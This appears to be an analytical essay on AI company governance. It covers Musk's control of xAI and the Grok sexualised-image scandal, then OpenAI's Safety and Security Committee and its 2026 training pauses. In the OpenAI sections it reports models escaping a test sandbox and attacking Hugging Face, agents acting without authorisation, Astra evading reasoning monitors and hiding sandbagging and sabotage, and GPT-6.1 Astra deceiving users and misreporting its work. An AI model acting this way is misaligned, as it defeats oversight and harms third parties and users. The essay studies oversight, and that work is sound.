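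Losing the status probably changed little in practice, because few of xAI's shareholders would have sued Musk for being careless about safety. The loss matters more as evidence that such a commitment may not last when one person controls the company, since shareholders can vote to give it up and a majority owner hardly needs anyone else's agreement.

### The Grok image scandal

At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. The victims included private individuals and children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* refers to tens of thousands of sexualised images of girls and women, while Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, puts the total at more than one million. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of image.

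In one of the earliest documented cases, Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI had not commented for days. Some people quoted an apology from Grok, but Grok had generated it at a user's request, and it was not a company statement.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Anyone could still create images for free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The restriction was weak because subscribers could still do the same harm and xAI now earned money from the feature. Over the next three days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X.

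On 14 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to all users of X, including paying users. The first restriction came twelve days after the case of the two girls, and the second came seventeen days after it. Once xAI decided to act, it could do so quickly because it needed no partner's consent and kept the rest of the chatbot running.

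xAI announced the restrictions in the company's name and did not say who had ordered them. Musk presumably approved them, since former employees describe him as making such decisions himself. One told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," according to The Decoder. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. A source told CNN that Musk had also resisted guardrails for Grok inside the company.

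Most of these people are anonymous, and some left xAI unhappy. Ha's article and The Decoder's both rely on The Verge's interviews, so they do not confirm each other. The strongest account is The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on documents and interviews with more than six former employees of X and xAI. According to the Post, xAI loosened its limits on sexual material to attract more users, and managers ignored repeated warnings from X's safety teams that the tools could produce sexual images of children.

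Musk and xAI said they were acting against illegal content by removing it, permanently suspending accounts and working with governments. But removing images one at a time leaves users free to make more. The safety teams had identified the danger before the scandal, and xAI switched off the capability only after several governments had become involved.

### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI had bought X the year before, so SpaceX now owned the company that built Grok and the network that spread its images, along with a large defence and satellite business. Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes. xAI's other investors received SpaceX shares, which made their influence over Grok even more remote.

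Ha reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving in the week after the announcement. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, found that only half of the twelve original co-founders remained. Musk suggested that some departures were meant to organise xAI better, and several people left to start something new. Only some of those leaving mentioned safety.

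These departures did not give the staff the leverage that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. People left in small groups, with different complaints, and Musk was not trying to keep a majority on his board. According to The Decoder, some used money from the SpaceX deal to start their own companies, so the merger made it easier for dissatisfied people to leave but did not force Musk to change anything.

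The merger may have made a stop easier to afford, because SpaceX earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet and could withdraw Grok for much longer than a separate xAI could have. SpaceX also depends on government contracts and licences, which gives governments more ways to put pressure on Musk. He would decide whether to use SpaceX's money to sustain a long halt.

### What a contract or a vote can override

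Microsoft could release OpenAI's models because it had a licence and kept the models on its own computers. A partner in that position can test and sell whatever the contract covers, even if the developer later regrets the handover, but it cannot make the developer train a new model or release one in the developer's own products. If the partner skips an agreed review, the developer can sue or refuse to deliver the next model, but OpenAI was in a poor position to do either while Microsoft was paying for its computers. OpenAI would have had a much stronger check on Microsoft if it had handed over GPT-4's weights only after the safety board approved the model.

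An owner with most of the votes can replace the directors, give up a public benefit commitment, merge the company into another or close a research laboratory. Zuckerberg and Musk rarely need to vote on a release, because as chief executives they can order it. Everyone below them knows that the same person would decide an appeal to the board. Neither man can override a contract with another company, a court order or a national ban, so outside pressure had more effect at Meta and xAI than internal warnings did.

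The same control makes a stop very secure once the owner wants it. If Musk withdrew Grok tomorrow, no investor could dismiss him and no partner could force him to reverse the decision. Altman's opponents at OpenAI could give an order but could not make it last. At Meta and xAI, only one person at each company could give an order that would have lasted, and he disagreed with the safety staff or was slow to act.

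A stop ordered by an owner also lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he may well take that danger more seriously than sexualised images, which he seems to have seen partly as a free speech issue. Zuckerberg accepted a ban on explicit conversations with younger teenagers but refused other limits. Neither man's record on chatbots reliably predicts what he would do about a system that might kill people. But if either man misjudged such a system, the employees who knew better would have to persuade him, leave or go to the authorities.

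## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI, unlike Meta and xAI, has a committee that can halt a release the chief executive wants. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. When the board formed the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). He stepped down from the committee later that year, and in September 2024 the board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution. The committee might have lost that authority in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring if two state attorneys general had not intervened.

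### Investors' money and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own operations, while the nonprofit concentrated on charity in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. A committee of the nonprofit's board would therefore have had no power to halt a release.

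Large sums soon depended on a restructuring of some kind. At the end of March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank Group's *Annual Report* (2025), $10 billion was due in April and up to $30 billion in December, but the December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI did not meet certain conditions. Reuters (2025) described the December payment as contingent on OpenAI's restructuring. On 25 October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that SoftBank's board had approved the last $22.5 billion, provided OpenAI completed the restructuring.

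OpenAI completed it three days later. SoftBank paid on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Other investors put $11 billion into the same round, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*.

In 2023 OpenAI's investors had no vote and could only pressure the directors after they had acted. SoftBank had leverage without a vote, because OpenAI would have lost up to $20 billion by keeping its old structure. But SoftBank's published terms did not specify how much control the nonprofit would keep.

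The attorneys general had more influence over that. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state. After both pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still told Bonta in a letter that month that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

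SoftBank's deadline probably helped the two attorneys general. A long court fight could have cost OpenAI more than the concessions they were asking for.

Investors did gain some power over directors. Not For Private Gain found that holders of two thirds of the company's shares can now remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, other shareholders would need about nine tenths of the remaining votes, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could punish a few directors for halting a model, but they could not quickly take over the board.

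### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is stricter than Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations, and OpenAI had to write it into the company's charter.

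The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the commercial company's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This lets it act on dangers for which OpenAI has set no threshold. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work covers chatbots' effects on people's mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

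Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. At other PBCs, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit.

### What the terms leave open

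The mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is too broad to decide many cases. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that all the leading AI companies say they want to benefit humanity. The rule stops a director from objecting that a delay would hurt shareholders, but the director could still argue that a new model will speed up medical research, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

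Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The change may matter little in law, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general reads that mission as including safe development. But it removes a word that a director could have quoted when arguing for a stop.

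Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions in this area, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution. In its September 2026 assessment, the coalition asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

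The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The committee also oversees model development, so it can presumably require safeguards during training. It is unclear whether it could order a training pause or switch off a model that only OpenAI's staff use. This matters because unreleased models have already done damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

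The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies it controls, but not over Microsoft. Since the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology have also covered AGI. If the committee halted a model that Microsoft already held, whether it could stop Microsoft from using the model would depend on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

### How a model reaches the committee

OpenAI's main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI research. Staff test a new model against these thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed one and whether the safeguards are good enough. Altman or someone he designates decides whether OpenAI can release the model.

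Kolter has mentioned a "final review", which suggests that the committee reviews important models as the last step before release. It can ask for more data or further safeguards, or halt the release.

OpenAI has not explained how this last step works. It last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the framework does not cover the committee's power to halt a release. A release may need the committee's consent, or it may go ahead unless the committee objects. Requiring consent would let the committee wait until it understands the test results, rather than having to find a problem before the release goes ahead.

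OpenAI also has few written rules for its most dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for this level to the framework before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, and it had paused some of Astra's training in the meantime. Without written standards, the committee has more freedom to refuse a release, but it has no agreed standard to cite when executives disagree.

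### Where information could get lost

The committee can act only on warnings that reach it, and the Hugging Face attack showed several ways they could fail to. Not For Private Gain set out the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, one team noticed that agents, models working on tasks by themselves, were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but the team did not understand what this meant. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

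Executives could not have told the committee what they did not know. Some employees did have warning signs, but there is no public evidence that anyone passed these on to the committee. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, which gives the members a reason to ask about them.

The next weak point is the company's own safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. If several teams now assess the risks, it may be harder for the committee to get one overall judgement of a model, but a specialist inside a product team might notice problems earlier.

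Kolter's right to information is also limited to what the commercial company's directors receive, so it does not help him if executives keep something from those directors. OpenAI's directors had this problem in 2023, when they concluded they could not trust what Altman told them. A separate provision of the memorandum lets the Foundation ask for research, models and employees' time, but someone has to know what to ask for.

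### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

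This is better evidence than any written rule, because it shows that a body outside the chief executive's control has required OpenAI to wait more than once, and that the company complied. Employees who expect questions from the committee may also test a model more thoroughly before they submit it, though the public would not see this effect.

But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. His words could describe a week's delay of a minor product or a three-month delay of a flagship model. It is also unclear whether either delay came after the restructuring. He had some reason to make the oversight sound effective, because he was describing his own committee's work in a case where OpenAI was the defendant, but inventing two delays under oath would have been a considerable risk.

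The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Nobody can tell from this record what would happen if the committee blocked a flagship model's release indefinitely and Altman disagreed.

In that case the committee could not dismiss him, because dismissal now requires the votes of two thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors. The Foundation's board could remove directors who defied the committee, but most of its members also sit on the company's board and would be disciplining themselves. An attorney general might be quicker to act than the Foundation.

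### Who sits on the committee

When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, who studies nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." On safety matters, directors must consider only the mission on either board, so the overlap is less of a legal problem than it looks. It is still a practical problem because the same people also plan OpenAI's growth and its sale of shares to the public.

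Six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, financial companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

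The directors' ties to customers could favor either faster releases or more caution. Customers want new models, but they also suffer when a model fails, and a bank has particular reason to fear one that is good at hacking. The ties still make it harder to call the directors independent, and the commercial company's board itself decides which directors qualify.

Adam D'Angelo's ties matter more because he has been on the safety committee since its creation. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring's first year, adds that he, Altman and Brockman own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. A long halt could reduce OpenAI's need for chips.

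The Foundation receives additional shares if the commercial company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this interest in growth could bias the committee towards speed. The money would go to charity, so it is less tempting than personal wealth, but its charitable purpose might make a fast release easier to defend as good for the mission.

The coalition's most practical complaint is about staff. All the committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that anyone works for them full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the coalition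 may be reading too much into his words, but they give little sign that he planned to hire staff for the committee.

The Foundation has the right to obtain staff for the committee. Under the memorandum, the commercial company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff, the main obstacle may be that the directors have not asked for any, rather than resistance from OpenAI's executives.

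The lawyers who wrote the coalition's assessment work at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and they opposed the restructuring. They still found enough evidence to rate OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases. They rated it "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face attack. That second rating is weaker, since carelessness in a test does not show that any director put profit first.

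### Changes since the assessment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He then founded a nonprofit research centre and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. He is only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. In his government work, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations to avoid a conflict of interest.

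Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a publicity move after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone much less likely to object to a release. When he joined, Christiano warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

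If the other members have stayed the same, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the commercial company's board. Assuming it decides by majority, Christiano and Kolter probably could not halt a release without persuading at least one of those three. But Christiano can tell when a test result does not support the conclusion executives draw from it, which partly makes up for the committee's lack of staff.

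OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The committee could then compare what executives tell it with what these organisations found.

On the same day, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the commercial company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. No court has tested these claims yet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues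 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, but it also bears on the restructuring terms, because he is one of the two officials who are supposed to enforce them. If subpoenas cannot get him a full account of past incidents, he would struggle to judge whether the committee was right to allow a particular model's release.

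The memorandum also requires the commercial company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the committee had used its powers and what staff it had. OpenAI does not appear to have published that report by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring.

### The promise to stop competing

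The attorneys general also made the commercial company adopt OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises a much larger stop. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders made the promise because they feared a race in the last stage of development would leave too little time for safety precautions. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

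Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. OpenAI has said little in public about how it regards the promise today or who would decide whether it applied. Its leaders would presumably have to judge whether a competitor was close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety, and they would have strong reasons to say no. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, which would make it easier for him to deny that anyone else was ahead.

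Keeping the promise would mean giving up much of a business that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The directors would have to ignore those investors' losses if they treated the choice as a safety decision, but weigh them if they treated it as business strategy.

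## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's leaders paused training twice and cancelled a model they had planned to release in October, though the company has shown no sign that it will stop competing. The first of these stops followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was losing a lot of money and earning much less than Anthropic.

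### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI had already halted one system on a small scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in ways OpenAI's usual tests had not caught, so the company paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

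The attack led to much broader stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, says the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff checked the research tasks one by one before restarting them. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

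The stop that got the most attention was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended.

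On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Forlini points out that OpenAI had already committed, in its published Preparedness Framework, to pausing development at this threshold.

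A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. The pause lasted about six weeks if it began right after the attack in mid-July. In its *Path to Astra* post of 1 September, OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it gave no test results for the run itself. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

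The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used just to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, less than five hours of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The new monitoring will cost far more in the long run, because it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and OpenAI has to keep paying for it after training restarts.

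### What OpenAI kept selling

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products kept running throughout. The news site tbreak told customers in the United Arab Emirates that the pause affected training, not the models they were already using, so they would notice it only through delayed releases. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

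OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning about it. By then the company had confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, but it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It sold the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and then to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

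OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for this decision. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. OpenAI also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of them, and Astra never did. But Forlini notes that Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests, and a model that can break into well-protected systems can do more damage each time it complies.

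OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. This restriction had a commercial cost, because OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue and has made them a priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic.

Monitoring was the weakest part of the case for release. OpenAI relies on software that reads a model's written reasoning and stops the model if it seems about to do something unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes committed sabotage unnoticed. Some researchers had called this one of the worst developments for AI safety to date, according to AInauten's *Researchers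 fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI’s Astra release*, which summarises a report by The Information.

OpenAI answered that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol did. Sol was already on sale, so moving its customers to Astra could well reduce the number of incidents. But OpenAI had just spent weeks extending its monitoring because it had failed to notice what its models were doing. It then chose to release a more capable model on which that monitoring worked less well, instead of waiting until it had monitors that worked better on Astra.

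### The second halt

Despite the security work in August, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company announced the halt around 25 September, within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Many early reports therefore linked the two. A later Reuters report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the halt to the September error.

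OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The condition for resuming is sensible, but only OpenAI could decide when it had been met.

Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. OpenAI had cut the training systems off from the internet and then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for restarting in August, because the company had looked for ways its defences could fail. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most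 advanced models, so the September halt had affected more of the company's own work than a training pause normally does.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the restart three weeks later, in its 23 October post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

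By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number helps explain why its leaders halted work a second time, and it also means they had missed a great deal of this activity before July.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed the report. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

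According to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about the model. In tests, it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for doing only what it was authorised to do and for telling users the truth about its work. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI would focus on making its next models safer.

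The decision to cancel the release differs from the training pauses in two ways. OpenAI acted on test results alone, without an accident forcing the decision and before anyone outside the company had used the model. It also gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. The cancellation is probably the best public example of OpenAI's leaders choosing safety over near-term revenue.

The sacrifice was fairly small, though. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the same week it announced the second training halt. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so customers got an improved Astra about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

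Customers would also have disliked the defects. A company that lets an agent handle its accounts does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Jain's reasons for holding the model back therefore also made commercial sense. Leaders would find it much harder to cancel a model that pleased every customer and was dangerous only because, for example, it could help a few of them build a weapon.

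### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has not said which person or committee ordered each stop, and it signed its posts about the pauses as a company. Altman publicly defended the August pause, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained it to reporters. Published accounts of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation mention the researchers who raised concerns and Jain, who gave the reasons for it. Altman normally has the final say on releases, so he probably approved the cancellation or at least accepted it.

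The Safety and Security Committee does not appear in any of these accounts. It may have played a part in private, but the two formal delays that Kolter, its chair, described in court came before these stops. There is no public evidence that the committee overruled an executive in any of the stops from July onwards.

OpenAI has also given people far below the board some authority to stop work. When its monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses how most release decisions work, where staff need proof to stop. It is unclear how often staff have used this rule, or what happens to an employee who halts an expensive run because of a false alarm.

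In 2023 nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision, but in 2026 the risk was that safety researchers would leave if the company did not slow down. Several senior people had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on keeping OpenAI to its mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Altman therefore had the support of the people who could have made a stop fail, and a practical reason to want it.

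### Slow growth and too few computers

OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to figures from investors that 刘 reports. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up. OpenAI's operating loss also widened, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The pauses cannot have caused any of this, because the quarter ended in June, before they began.

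These figures imply costs of about $19 billion in three months, or over $200 million a day. A training pause reduces these costs only slightly, and it gives competitors time. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so investors could compare them directly.

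Shareholders do not seem to have publicly opposed the pauses, and their reported complaints were about growth. Private pressure is harder to rule out. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another found the warnings credible. OpenAI's investors may well be similarly divided. They also had little time to organise against pauses that lasted a few weeks, especially as OpenAI announced some of them only after they had ended.

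The delay to Astra did little to reduce demand for it. When OpenAI released the model, demand exceeded the company's capacity, and some paying users could not get access. Altman called the launch a mess, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra需求空前，OpenAI称必要时会暂停Pro新增订阅* (2026). Users complained that the servers were full and that Astra used up their allowances too quickly. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan on 11 September, even though it had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023. The pause did not affect existing subscribers, other plans or sales to developers.

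The shortage reduced the business OpenAI lost by delaying Astra, because it could not have served many more customers if it had launched earlier. But the shortage also meant that running safeguards left OpenAI with fewer computers to serve people it was turning away. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever customers have it use tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". It kept the monitoring anyway, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a two-week pause, because the monitoring takes up computers for as long as customers use the model.

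### How much the stops prove

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She argued that companies do not need to delay for any fixed period but should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards. By that standard, OpenAI's short pauses were acceptable if it used them to fix the problem. The September error suggests that it did not give itself enough time in August. But its leaders halted training again within a month, and they might not have done so if they had wanted only the publicity of a pause.

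Some of the online commenters whom 刘 quotes called the August pause fashionable marketing. Others worried that companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, because outsiders cannot tell a safety pause from a failed run. The suspicion is reasonable, and better outside checks would help to settle it. But it fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because OpenAI confirmed that this model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. That was embarrassing to admit just before a conference for the developers who buy its models.

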